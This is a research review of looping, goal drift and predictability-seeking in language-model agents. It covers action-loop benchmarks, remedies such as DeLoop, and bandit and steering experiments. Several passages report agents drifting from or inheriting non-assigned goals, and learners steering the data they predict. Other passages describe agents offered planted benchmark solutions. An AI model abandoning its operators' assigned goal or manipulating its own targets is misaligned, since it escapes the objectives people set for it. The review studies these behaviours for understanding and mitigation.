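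A state can attract a process because many paths lead through it, and those same paths can make the next step hard to predict. On a star-shaped map with a centre and five tips, a walker at a tip can only move to the centre, and a walker at the centre is equally likely to move to any tip. The walker spends half its time at the centre, more than anywhere else, although its next move is uncertain only there. The entropy of that move is 1.61 nats at the centre and zero at the tips.

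The walker obeys a rule that physicists call detailed balance. If $\pi(f)$ is the share of time spent in state $f$ and $P(g\mid f)$ the chance of moving from $f$ to $g$, then

$$\pi(f)\,P(g\mid f)=\pi(g)\,P(f\mid g).$$

*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* reports that GPT-5 Nano's word chain and an agent that searched for formulas both followed this rule within measurement error. The rule lets researchers rank states by their potential, which is lower for states the process visits more often. Under a potential function fitted to the formula agent's behaviour, about 70 percent of its common moves led to a lower potential. Formulas with lower potential didn't necessarily match the data better. The agent therefore tended to move toward certain formulas, but as the walker shows, that doesn't establish how predictable its next step was once it reached them.

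Some loops break down by becoming less predictable. Full-duplex speech models, which can listen and talk at the same time, may lapse into gibberish in long conversations. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examined 2,750 stretches of speech and found that predictive entropy stayed near zero while the speech was readable and was far higher in most of the gibberish. In text, G. and Lindsey also saw entropy rise over long runs of the base version of Llama at a high temperature.

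Text can be predictable without an attractor. A model that counts upward from 1 gives each token a probability close to 1 and never returns to an earlier number.

The late messages in Anthropic's transcripts that repeat the same emoji hundreds of times probably have low surprisal. It is hard to guess whether the poetic messages before them do too. Researchers could find out by taking an open model that reaches the same state, such as Qwen3 235B, recording its entropy at every turn, and comparing that with its entropy in equally long conversations where a person writes half the messages.

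### What outside input changes

New material can interrupt these loops, depending on its content. Wang and colleagues edited 5 percent of the text after every paraphrase. Replacing words with synonyms, which the next paraphrase can easily undo, lowered the cycle score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. In shorter runs from the 1,000-round study, random insertions made the conversations fluctuate without leading them anywhere new.

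Information a model couldn't have supplied itself may help keep its output changing. In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models from three providers repeatedly revised their own answers. Without outside checks, they introduced almost no new phrasing by the sixth or seventh revision, though accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. In other runs, the researchers added one step of outside verification at the third revision. The amount of change between versions then rose by 28 percent, from 0.148 to 0.190, and some change continued afterwards.

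In the same experiment, the entropy of the characters in the text stayed about the same while the revisions stalled. A copy of a complicated paragraph has the same character entropy as the original, but a reader who has just seen the original can predict the copy almost perfectly. An agent rereading its own unchanged plan is like that reader, so character entropy would miss the kind of predictability that matters for drift.

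Szeider's agents also received some outside input, because the operator answered their messages. One Claude Opus 4.1 agent had linked its situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. When the operator questioned the connection, the agent acknowledged that it tended to favor attractive but loose analogies, and turned to scientific theories instead. The o3 agents kept making progress on their projects over ten cycles while sending fewer than one message per run on average, so frequent contact wasn't necessary for that progress.

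Adding a second language model brings in limited novelty. Rotating among four models didn't break the paraphrase cycle, and mixing models from different developers didn't reliably make the long conversations more varied. Models trained on similar text may produce similar continuations. An agent working on a task constantly receives input that doesn't come from such models, such as a failed test or an unexpected file, unless its own actions keep producing the same result.

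## Loops and stalls in agents working on tasks

Agents working on a task still repeat themselves, even though they get outside input and have a reason to move on when something doesn't work. Feedback drift could be the cause, if each repeat in the history makes the next one more likely. But an agent may also repeat an action because it has lost the record of doing it, because a tool gave it misleading output, or because it can't find a better step.

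### How often agents repeat actions

*TIDE* (2026) counts an agent as looping only if it completes a cycle of actions that returns it to the same state, then immediately repeats that cycle. Pressing a dead button twice counts, because an action that changes nothing is a one-step cycle. The loop ratio is the percentage of all actions that belong to such repeats. The table shows this ratio for five of the 17 models, which crossed a grid with holes (FrozenLake), did household chores in a text game (AlfWorld), stacked blocks (BlocksWorld), shopped online (WebShop) and solved Sudoku puzzles.

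| Model | FrozenLake | AlfWorld | BlocksWorld | WebShop | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 10.4 | 51.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 | 36.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 |

The strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had looping rates of at most 0.2 percent in every environment. Larger models in a family usually looped less, but the larger Qwen3 model looped slightly more in FrozenLake. The environment mattered as much as the model. Phi-4-reasoning rarely repeated itself in four environments but spent over a third of its actions on repeats in the fifth. A general pull toward repetition would hardly explain that difference.

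*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition. It counted a run as looping if even one tool call exactly matched an earlier call and returned exactly the same result. On CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that agents solve by calling tools, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history available. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, in 21.3 percent. Some of these repeats may have been sensible checks whose answer had not changed. Only 6.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's actions were repeats, which means that many of its looping runs consisted mostly of other actions.

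Runs in which the agent looped failed more often. When a program shortened the agents' histories, Qwen3-8B failed in 85 percent of looping runs and 68 percent of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 percent and 12 percent. Qwen3-8B's looping runs also took 10.5 more actions on average. But a hard task can cause both looping and failure, so these gaps don't measure the effect of looping itself.

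### One loop, step by step

One of the loops Chen and colleagues recorded comes from a task of counting clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had one tool to find an unvisited online server and another to mark a server as visited.

The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. The agent did some other work but didn't mark the server as visited. It then ran the same search twice more and got the same server each time. Later in the run it marked the server, which allowed the search to return something new.

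Nothing had changed between the searches, so anyone who understood the tool could have predicted the second and third results. An agent might repeat the search because it preferred predictable results, because it had forgotten whether it had marked the server, or because it wrongly expected the search to move on by itself.

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a much longer loop at the software company Funnel. An agent for answering questions about company data, running on the open model GLM-5.2, repeated one database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. Every query succeeded. In one of the runs, the agent kept repeating the query to get the remaining data from a tool that only ever showed a preview of 20 rows. It was looking for data it hadn't seen, but a log of its actions would look just like the log of an agent that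 preferred a familiar result.

### Entropy falls before the loop starts

If feedback drift causes loops, an agent's choices should become more predictable before it starts repeating itself. Duan, Shieh and colleagues found this in agents that work by typing commands (*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*). They calculated the entropy of each action from the probabilities of its tokens. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy diverged from its level in other runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. A program can detect this change during a run by comparing the agent's recent actions with a baseline from runs without loops.

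*TIDE* also found lower entropy on looping steps than on other steps, and attributes most loops to overconfidence. That comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because an agent that is already copying its last action will have low entropy anyway. In Duan and colleagues' runs, entropy fell before the looping began, which makes their result the best evidence of feedback drift in agents working on tasks. But an agent that has run out of other approaches might also settle on one command and become more confident in it.

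Changing the history helps to separate these explanations. Duan and colleagues tried replacing it with a summary, and separately tried raising the temperature when needed:

| Model | Loop rate | With adaptive temperature | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Summarizing the history does not change the sampling rule, so the drop in loops suggests that the contents of the history contributed to them. The loop rate fell only to 92 percent of its original level for one model and 70 percent for the other. But a summary of a stuck run may preserve the idea the agent was stuck on, so these figures could understate the role of the history.

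### Losing the record of an action

Chen and colleagues found that summaries can make looping worse. Qwen3-8B's loop rate on CodeGym rose from 29.0 to 57.3 percent when a program summarised all but the latest messages once the history passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 percent with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1 to 61.9 percent on the tasks long enough to trigger a summary, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at about 44 percent. A summary can remove both a repetitive pattern and the record of what the agent has already done. Which effect matters more probably differs between long terminal sessions and CodeGym tasks of about 15 steps.

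To test the effect of the record directly, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from the middle of CodeGym runs and prepared two versions of each history. One version kept the agent's latest completed call and its result, and the other left them out. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the history included the call and its result, and in 48.8 percent when it didn't.

The agent mostly used its history to avoid repeating actions. This is the reverse of what happens with plain text, where a single earlier copy of a sentence makes its words more likely to appear again. If earlier actions had the same effect on the agent, deleting the record of them should have reduced repeats.

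A second test varied the history in more detail. It used 150 points where the agent had looped for the first time, and 80 points where an earlier call had returned a different result, so that calling again was reasonable. These are the percentages of samples in which Qwen3-8B chose the action in question:

| What the history contained | Where the agent had looped | Where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
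| Only events before the action first ran | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the action | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| The same, plus a note giving the result it would return | 29.0 | 20.6 |
| Everything up to the action's first run | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Everything up to the present | 16.5 | 51.7 |
| Everything up to the present, without the action's record | 53.3 | 64.8 |

Mentioning the action did not change how often the agent chose it. Running the action made an immediate repeat rare, but the repeat rate rose from 4.9 to 16.5 percent as more events followed. Drift might explain that rise, or the agent might be paying less attention to the record of the action as it gets older.

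The third row also bears on predictability seeking. A note stating an action's result makes that result almost certain in advance, so an agent drawn to predictable observations should choose the action more often with the note than without it. Qwen3-8B chose it less than half as often. The test isn't clean, because an agent that already knows an answer has less reason to ask for it, but it suggests that any attraction to a known result was too weak to outweigh the action's loss of usefulness.

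Qwen3-8B often looped even when it still had the information it needed, so lost records don't explain every loop. It looped in 29.0 percent of runs with nothing removed from its context, and in 25.2 percent of the summarised runs it repeated a call that its context still contained verbatim. When summaries were designed to list past actions, loop rates were still between 52.0 and 62.7 percent.

These tests also mostly concern the first repeat. A tenth repeat might make an eleventh more likely, as happens in text. With the full history, repeats made up 2.3 percent of the first five steps and 13.9 percent of steps 16 to 20 in the runs that got that far. Drift would produce such a rise, but by then the agent also has more earlier calls to repeat, and the easier tasks have ended.

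*TIDE* removed the history entirely in FrozenLake, where the agent can see the whole grid and doesn't need to remember anything. Seven of the 17 models did better without their history, mostly by a little. Phi-4-reasoning improved most, from 48.8 to 70.7 on a score that rewards both finishing and finishing early. Yet it had spent only 1.4 percent of its actions on loops, so the history must have lowered its score in some other way.

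### Confusing tools and missing limits

In the database case, the preview tool didn't make clear that it would never return the full data. Some of the agent's saved instructions also named tables that didn't exist. Funnel had randomly assigned each task to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude got past most of these problems. GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task and Claude 11. Bad tools made looping possible, but the model affected whether the agent got stuck. *armincat* doesn't compare the original tool with a clearer one, so we can't tell how much of the looping the tool caused.

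Agents that operate a computer through its screen also get stuck in loops. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, GPT-4o had a loop ratio of 36.8 percent when paired with a smaller model that located items on the screen. For four of the five systems that *TIDE* examined in detail there, about half of all looping actions were clicks. A click that misses its button leaves the screen unchanged, so the agent may try the same click again. *TIDE* concludes that these agents need to locate items more accurately, which is a plausible reading of the logs, though nobody tested it by correcting the clicks.

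An agent can also keep looping because its software fails to stop it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one project, the program asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the answer, with no maximum number of attempts. In another, when the model gives an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again.

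Hou and colleagues analysed code and didn't measure how often models get caught in these loops. A missing limit explains why a loop lasts, but not why the model keeps giving unusable answers. Agents in CodeGym looped even with a limit of 30 turns.

### When the agent has no better step

Chen and colleagues also tried blocking any call the agent had already made and returning the earlier result with a warning. This cut the share of runs with an executed loop from 57.3 to 5.7 percent. But Qwen3-8B still *proposed* a repeated call in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as before. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.3 percent, so repeated calls weren't the main thing keeping it from solving its tasks.

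One reason is that the agent often couldn't recognise a better action. At 250 points where it had looped, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the repeated action and to the action that later broke the loop. The loop-breaking action had the higher probability at 49.6 percent of the points, about the rate expected by chance.

Making sampling more random didn't reduce looping either. The loop rate was 57.3 percent with greedy decoding, 63.3 percent at a temperature of 0.7, and 65.7 percent with a penalty on repeated tokens. These are single runs, and Duan and colleagues did reduce looping in other agents by raising the temperature. One possible explanation is that an agent can word its reasoning differently each time and still choose the same command, so randomness that breaks a loop in its text may not break a loop in its actions.

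Chen and colleagues' main remedy, DeLoop, trains the model on its own loops. A program searches past runs for a repeated action and then for the next action in the same run that wasn't a repeat. In the server example, it would pair the third search with the marking of the server. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the later action over the repeat, given the history just before the repeat. The method needs no answer key, and most of the pairs came from failed runs. These are the results on CodeGym with summarised histories:

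| Model | Loop rate | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

After training, the smallest model stopped looping and still solved about as many tasks. On the 164 tasks it answered quickly, it succeeded in 30.1 percent of runs, after an average of 2.7 steps. Before training, it had succeeded equally often on those tasks after 13 steps. The extra searching had barely helped there, and the model had looped mostly because it was stuck.

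The success rates of the two larger models rose by about seven points, recovering most of what they had lost when the program began summarising their histories. These models had apparently wasted some of their turns repeating steps when better ones were available, although the training may have helped in other ways.

The smallest model learned to submit a final answer more often, rather than how to get out of each loop. When the researchers gave it histories that ended just before a repeat, it submitted an answer in 24.0 percent of cases, up from 3.6 percent, and repeated the action in 6.0 percent, down from 15.6 percent. It still chose the recorded loop-breaking action about 20 percent of the time. Shorter runs leave less time to loop, but repeats also became rarer at each stage of a run. In steps 6 to 10, for example, they fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent of steps.

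The remedy worked less well where the model already failed almost every task. On ScienceWorld's simulated experiments, Qwen3-8B looped in 96.5 percent of runs and succeeded in 3.5 percent before this training. After training on loops from several environments, it still looped in 83.5 percent and succeeded in 1.5 percent.

### Noisy observations and fewer loops

Giving an agent worse information sometimes reduces looping. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), a model directed a robot arm to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the model has to discover. OpenAI's o1 opened the box in eight of ten trials whether it received plain camera images or an exact description of the parts. It reached that success rate after 11 steps with the images and 15 with the description, even though it misread the outcome of about a fifth of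 its actions from the images.

To find out whether such errors could help, Zenkri and Brock simulated the box and had GPT-4o choose the moves. After each move, the program had a chance of between 0 and 60 percent, depending on the noise level, of reporting the opposite of what had happened. In 30 trials at each level, success rose from 23.3 percent without noise to about 66 percent when 40 percent of the reports were false, then fell at higher noise levels.

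Loops followed the reverse pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three moves appeared twice in a trial. About 80 percent of trials without noise contained a loop, and the share was about a quarter lower at the best noise level. The correlation between looping and success was −0.69. They suggest that accurate reports keep a loop going, because a failed push leaves the box unchanged and the model then reads the same description again.

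The experimenters set the noise level, so the simulation is reasonable evidence that noise raised success. They only observed the loops, so the correlation can't show that fewer loops led to more success. A trial ends when the box opens, and a trial that ends after five moves is too short to contain two separate copies of a three-move sequence. Success would reduce the number of loops even if loops did no harm. A false report might also make the model try a part it had been ignoring, which could both open the box and interrupt a repeated sequence.

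A better test would keep the reports accurate and prevent the loops another way. Chen and colleagues' blocker did roughly this on CodeGym, and agents succeeded about as often as before. The lockbox might give a different result, since it allows so few moves that a blocked agent would have to try something new.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the agent seeks predictability. Because 40 percent of reports are false, the result of every move has an entropy of at least 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two outcomes. No move has a predictable result, so the agent's choices can't show whether it would prefer one.

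### Following an earlier goal

An agent's past can also influence what it works toward. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the agent's original objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's overall goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had instructions to pursue profit first. After 2 to 64 steps, it had to notice that this phase was over, sell the polluting companies and buy cleaner ones.

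Most agents persisted more in pursuing profit the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never showed drift in 240 runs, but in the hardest setting it often failed to sell the polluting shares it already held.

Arike and colleagues then changed parts of the history to find the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token greatly reduced drift in nearly every case, so length alone doesn't explain the drift. In another test, they erased the history but left the agent with the same shares. A longer profit phase then no longer led to more drift, which rules out the growing complexity of the portfolio as the cause and suggests that the recorded behaviour is responsible.

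The researchers also replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless sentences. Agents performed worse later when they had seen more of these sentences, as if copying the pattern. Most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers treat this test as only suggestive.

Newer models resist direct pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same fund with profit as the assigned goal, and added messages urging the agent to care about emissions. Every model they tested except GPT-4o-mini stayed on its goal for 30 steps, with minor fluctuations. When the newer models took over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to shift money away from the assigned goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it.

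In a harder version, where the goal changed, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell what GPT-4o-mini had bought. Only GPT-5.1 recovered fully and consistently across all the fund experiments. The effect was much weaker when the agents prioritized patients in an emergency-room queue, a simpler task where most models recovered.

A model can therefore follow a history that isn't its own, so this effect doesn't require the greater confidence that post-trained models show on their own text. But the history in this simulation also included messages praising the drifting agent's new direction, and a model that takes over might reasonably read them as a sign of what its employer now wants. Removing the praise while keeping the trades would show how much of the inherited drift is copying.

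Some models also have trouble switching goals once they have started working. When Menon and colleagues changed the assigned goal after 15 steps of a model's own work, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. The same Claude model usually switched when it could reason at length first, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

Goal drift resembles feedback drift because in both, earlier behaviour shapes later behaviour. Neither team measured entropy, so it is unclear whether the agents' choices became steadily more predictable. The results also give no particular support to predictability seeking, because buying the same kind of shares makes an agent's next purchase easier to predict but does little to make the next quarter's prices or news more predictable.

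### Long tasks that agents complete

Agents' success on long tasks limits how strong any of these effects can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) that the length of task a model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Menon and colleagues cite this result.

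An agent that often became permanently stuck couldn't complete long tasks reliably. If each action in a 1,000-action task had a 0.1 percent chance of starting a loop that the agent never left, loops alone would ruin 63 percent of attempts. An agent that succeeds at such tasks half the time must get stuck less often or be able to recover. Much of the evidence for frequent loops comes from far weaker models.

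Many software tasks also give a stuck agent new information when its program fails a test, and training based on whether the agent's work succeeds encourages it to use that information. Agents often overcome any pull toward repetition or familiar results under these conditions.

An agent's preference for predictable states doesn't always affect its success rate. If two approaches would both solve a problem, an agent that always picks the one with more predictable results scores the same as an agent with no such preference. The preference would matter more in open-ended research, where the agent chooses which questions to pursue and no test fails when it avoids unfamiliar ones. The long-task results don't cover that kind of research.

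## Choice experiments: do agents avoid or ignore the unexpected?

A direct test of whether agents seek predictability would offer an agent options that differ only in how predictable their results are. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with language model agents. Several experiments come close, and most suggest habit or inattention rather than a preference for predictable results.

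### Looking for steering in language models

In 2022, two researchers looked for steering in four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which preceded ChatGPT. Each prompt told the model to choose between two answers with equal probability. One answer was harmless and the other was false or offensive, and they were labeled neutrally as A and B in either order. The researchers recorded only the probabilities of the two labels. Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four models clearly leaned away from the offensive answer's label, compared with base GPT-3 models and with control prompts. The prompts reused about 32 pairs of answers in about 25 templates, so they were far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

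A model that avoids a harmless label may be planning ahead to avoid the offensive text that follows it. But the researchers later realised that a short-sighted model could also avoid the label, because it appears next to the offensive text in the prompt and training may have taught the model to avoid anything associated with such text. They planned a follow-up to compare prompts that need only a label with prompts that also make the model repeat the answer. A far-sighted model should avoid the label for the offensive text more strongly when it also has to repeat the answer.

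Offensive text isn't necessarily hard to predict, so even a clear result would not have shown predictability seeking. The researchers also suggested a test that would show it, in which very easy text follows a rare token. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data, and in one case it is followed by a strange string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a". A faithful predictor would write the strange string after "this" about once in 10,000 attempts.

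The strange string has a surprisal of 9.2 nats, but the letters after it have almost none. If ordinary text averages 2.5 nats per token, writing the string lowers the total surprisal of any passage of four tokens or more. A model that steered toward predictable text would therefore write the string much more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

Neither the follow-up nor this test seems to have led to published results. Later work has mostly studied pre-caching, in which a model computes information that will help it predict later text, without steering what that text will be. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little pre-caching in small models like GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

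### A test where steering pays

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test for learning systems. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, which both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the next $y_1$ will be exactly 0 instead of random.

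The loss is the squared error. If $y_1$ normally has variance $\sigma^2$ and $y_2$ has variance 1, the expected loss per round is

$$\sigma^2+1\ \text{for a learner that predicts 0 for both},\qquad 0+(1+0.5^2)=1.25\ \text{for one that steers}.$$

Steering increases the current prediction error on $y_2$ by 0.25 but removes the error on the next $y_1$. It reduces total error over time whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

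Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. They learned to predict 0 for both numbers, because each update improves only the current predictions. But learners could fail at high rates when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that had made its own targets easier to predict had a lower loss when the program compared learners, so it was more likely to be copied. *Joint Scoring Rules* also lists development methods other than gradient updates among the ways a predictor could come to influence what it predicts.

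In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. Training that counts only the current reward should teach the agent to always defect. Yet some forms of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, produced agents that cooperated. Krueger and colleagues could prevent failures in both tests by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. Rotation worked poorly in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made readers' interests drift faster and further.

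These tests evaluate learning methods, so applying one to a finished language model requires a way to give it a goal. Researchers proposed two in 2023. One is to explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The other is to fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding only the current round, and then see whether it cooperates. Steering after that training would be stronger evidence, although a capable model might recognise the game from descriptions in its training data. There seem to be no published results for either method.

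### Imitating someone who plans ahead

Even if a language model failed such a test, it might only be imitating a far-sighted character. People who plan ahead wrote much of its training text, so it may cooperate with its future self because it predicts that such a person would. A prompt can also make a model look far-sighted. If the prompt introduces a dialogue in which the assistant never says anything offensive, a good predictor will avoid openings that usually lead to offensive remarks.

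Models readily copy preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and gave examples of people preferring one of them. The models then favoured safe payments in that currency, though less strongly when this cost them more. They showed a similar bias when the examples revealed no preference between the currencies, as when people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Scientific papers also influenced the models, which showed more loss aversion the more of it a paper reported in people, even though the papers described it as a bias.

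An experimenter could make imitation less likely by setting the test in an invented language or an unfamiliar world. Testing many prompts would also help distinguish imitation from a stable tendency, because an imitated character should change with the prompt. An agent that avoids the unknown while playing a character may do as much harm as one with a stable tendency, but a new prompt might be enough to fix the imitation.

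### Solutions that agents leave unused

There is much more evidence on how agents respond to useful information they didn't expect. Engländer and colleagues, who found that agents rarely used planted solutions on AppWorld, also ran experiments on Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench, a set of bugs in real software. In both, they put the solution in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts per task.

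| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution | Success of gpt-oss-120b, without → with a planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

"Used" includes any command that referred to the solution, even one that only opened the file. The Terminal-Bench prompt also included an instruction to investigate every file the agent found. With a more basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23 percent of attempts instead of 37 percent. The fuller prompt also raised its success on the original tasks from 40.0 to 44.5 percent, so exploring was useful even without a planted answer.

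On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the file more often when it reasoned more. Among attempts in which it saw the file, it used it in 18 percent at the lowest reasoning setting and 46 percent at the highest. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any reasoning setting. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made almost no difference.

Giving agents a dedicated file editor made them use the solution less. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's rate of use fell from 17.4 to 11.3 percent, while its success rate rose. Narrow training had a similar effect. A version of Command A trained on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solution in 3.7 percent of attempts, compared with 6.3 percent for a version trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. The narrowly trained version solved more AppWorld tasks with one attempt (44.2 against 34.5 percent) but fewer with ten (65.8 against 69.0 percent).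 This suggests output narrowing, meaning that it had learned a smaller range of approaches.

### Distrust, reluctance to cheat and habit

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents ignore a file called `solution.sh` because they suspect a trap. They had GLM-4.7 classify what agents wrote in the three turns after seeing the solution, and it found no case where an agent gave suspicion as its reason. When agents left the solution unused, they never mentioned it in 50 to nearly 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. In most of the other cases, they mentioned it and moved on. Agents may not write down all their reasons, but they used the solution more often when they reasoned more, which also counts against deliberate avoidance.

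Reluctance to cheat is harder to rule out. The classification had no category for it, and the closest one, a preference for the agent's own approach, covered at most 4.9 percent of cases. gpt-oss-120b ran the file in 95 percent of attempts when the prompt told it to. But that instruction also gives permission, so an agent that had been reluctant to cheat and one that had overlooked the file would both respond to it.

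A vaguer prompt is more informative because it didn't permit or recommend copying. When gpt-oss-120b first saw the file, the researchers inserted a message asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. Use of the file rose from 37 to 53 percent, and success rose from 56 to 60 percent. Inattention therefore explains at least part of the gap.

Engländer and colleagues think that training teaches agents to ignore what they weren't looking for. In the example runs used for training, tools usually return what the expert agent expected, so the model has few chances to learn from a result that should change its plan. The effects of the file editor and of narrow training fit this explanation. But exposing agents to a few surprises in training is evidently not enough, since three attempts to train more curious agents failed to raise the rate. One attempt used runs with curious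 first steps, and another used runs in which files disappeared and later returned.

None of this is good evidence that agents avoid surprising results. An agent would have to consider opening a file before it could avoid it for having unpredictable contents, and most agents gave no sign of considering it. In another comparison, the researchers renamed the file `README.md`, a common name for files that agents routinely open. If gpt-oss-120b were drawn to the familiar, it should have used the file more often under this name, but it used it at a rate of 37.5 percent with the new name and 37.1 percent with the original.

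### Choosing the same option again and again

Bandit tasks, named after slot machines, test exploration more directly. A player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and must decide when to stay with the best option so far and when to try another.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 look for gold on two planets. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds per condition. When each planet yielded gold 25 percent of the time, people in an earlier study had divided their choices about evenly. The models' choices were also fairly even on average across games, but at temperature 0, the models chose the same planet in at least 80 percent of rounds in 90 to 97 percent of games. After a round without gold, they switched planets only 3 to 9 percent of the time.

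Sticking with one planet didn't reduce the amount of gold the models could expect in this version, since both planets were equally good. When one planet gave gold 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, the models chose the better planet in at least 95 percent of rounds at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 and Gemini found gold about 73 and 74 times per game, respectively, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing the better planet. The pattern mostly held at higher temperatures, but at temperature 2 Gemini switched so often that it found gold only 50 times.

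Predictability can't explain much of this. A 25 percent chance and a 75 percent chance have the same entropy, 0.56 nats, so the two planets are equally predictable in both versions of the game once a player knows the odds. An untried planet is slightly less predictable, at 0.69 nats if the player considers gold and no gold equally likely. The order of the options seems to have mattered more. In round 1, the models almost always chose X, the first option named, and early rewards then reinforced whichever choice had earned them. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

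The researchers fitted a simple learning model to these choices. After a payoff $r$, the estimated value $V$ of the chosen planet changes by

$$\Delta V=A\,(r-V),$$

where $A$ is the learning rate. Another parameter sets how consistently the player picks the planet with the higher estimate. The language models had low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22 when the planets were equal, and their consistency was at the highest value the fit allowed. The researchers acknowledge that this ceiling could mean the learning model is wrong, and suggest adding a separate tendency to repeat earlier choices. If that version fitted better, it would favour a copying habit over firm beliefs about the planets.

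Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, found that agents drew strong conclusions from too little evidence, and that the entropy of their actions collapsed. Changing how the model sampled tokens wasn't enough to make them explore. Changing the model's internal activations, using a direction calculated from entropy-weighted activations, made the agents' actions more varied and led them to express more uncertainty about their decisions. The lack of exploration therefore seems to come from the model's confidence in its choice, not just from the sampling rule. However, an agent can be confident about which action to take without being able to predict the outcome.

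### A stable choice and a predictable result

An experimenter can separate stubbornness from a preference for predictability by using two buttons with equal average payoffs. One always pays 5 coins. The other pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its result has an entropy of 0.69 nats. After a while, the experimenter swaps the payoffs.

| Agent's rule | Button it settles on | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
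| Repeat the first choice | The one it pressed first | Keeps pressing it |
| Prefer predictable payoffs | The certain one | Moves to the other button once it learns of the swap |
| Switch after any payoff of zero | The certain one | Moves to the other button after a zero |

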